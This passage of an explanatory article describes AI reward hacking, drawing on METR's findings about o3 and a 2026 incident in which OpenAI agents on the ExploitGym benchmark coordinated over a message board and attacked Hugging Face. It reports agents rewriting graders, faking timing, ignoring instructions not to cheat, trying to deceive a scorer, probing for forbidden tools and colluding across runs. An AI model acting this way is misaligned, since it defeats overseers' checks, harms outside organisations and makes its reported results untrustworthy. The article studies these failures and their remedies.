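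A lower weight on user ratings might have prevented the failure, but OpenAI had no measurement that showed the need for one. A test for sycophancy would probably have shown it, and OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process. The company had also overruled a warning from testers because its metrics looked good. It said that it would now give more weight to testers' impressions, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if A/B tests looked good.

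### Agents that rewrite their own tests

An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how recent agents behaved on programming and research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Its code instead found the correct answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced part of the grader with code that always reported success.

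METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the full scoring code on RE-Bench may have made cheating easier and prompted o3 to try it. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

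Even these rates may be too low. METR compared two detection methods on runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search for suspiciously high scores found three cases of cheating, and a language model that read the runs found four, with two cases in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is $3\times4/2=6$, one more than the five they found between them. Subtle cheating may escape both methods, which would make the true number higher.

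The agents could recognise that cheating was not what people wanted. When METR showed o3 one of its plans to cheat and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that o3 was the most prone of five models to such behaviour, and that it often behaved this way even when told not to.

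METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what training had rewarded, because it did not itself reward o3 for its score. Under this explanation, flawed graders rewarded cheating during training. But METR did not observe o3's training, and it considers other explanations. The model may have treated some tasks as games in which an unconventional solution was part of the challenge. On some tasks, o3's responses also consistently described its actions as fitting the user's intention.

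When a monitor finds an exploit, METR recommends repairing the grader to remove it rather than punishing the model, which may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In a trial with OpenAI, METR also found that a language model could detect o3's cheating from its written reasoning. Closer monitoring is therefore a useful remedy as long as the reasoning stays readable.

### The Hugging Face incident

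In July 2026, AI agents that were trying to pass a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

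Two reports appeared on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, and a separate technical report gives more detail.

Both reports attribute the problem to tasks that agents apparently could not solve. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one that a model had already solved.

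METR reports that the benchmark's creators think 30–40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. If so, models had already found correct flags for at least 70 of those tasks. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI's scorer had been accepting flags that agents got in other ways.

The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and so expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this effort could not have improved their scores.

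METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary, reports that this was the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning. Other agents hoped to find solutions to specific tasks or gain access to shared systems. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more than METR does, though it also describes the agents' concern about the scorer. Early commentary, such as Willison (2026), assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

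METR's interpretation has better support than the early commentary because it draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's analysis and says it can't rule out deliberate deception by the model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report mentions every important removal.

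Reward hacking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Some refused to take part, and one hesitated because the attack was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks, and believes that this training also led to the unauthorised cooperation.

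### How training and scoring contributed

In its technical report, OpenAI says that cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the main model involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The model also increasingly probed its environment for tools it was not supposed to use.

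This is a more direct explanation than METR could give for o3, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

In October, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, reported that Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors had analysed the scoring. An agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour. An agent that is going to fail anyway loses nothing by trying to cheat, which is the same incentive as the one for guessing on factual questions.

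A penalty for getting caught would change that, but, as METR warned, it could also reward better-hidden cheating. Giving credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would address the problem more directly. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Less optimisation at test time might also have helped, since the longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to join the message board. But OpenAI had allowed very long reasoning to measure the most its models could do.

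The evidence for closer monitoring is stronger. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models in many other settings, but not in this evaluation. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

An internal team at OpenAI had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. As with GPT-4o, someone noticed a problem, but the company did not act in time.

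The incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Later reports suggest that there were many more incidents. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, describes a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during tests but made only 27 public. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti OpenAI, oltre 100 organizzazioni colpite* reports that OpenAI's agents affected more than 100 organisations, and that the company is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts alleged incidents and the second counts organisations.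 Neither article gives the total number of test runs or the number of incidents that began with an agent trying to raise its score.
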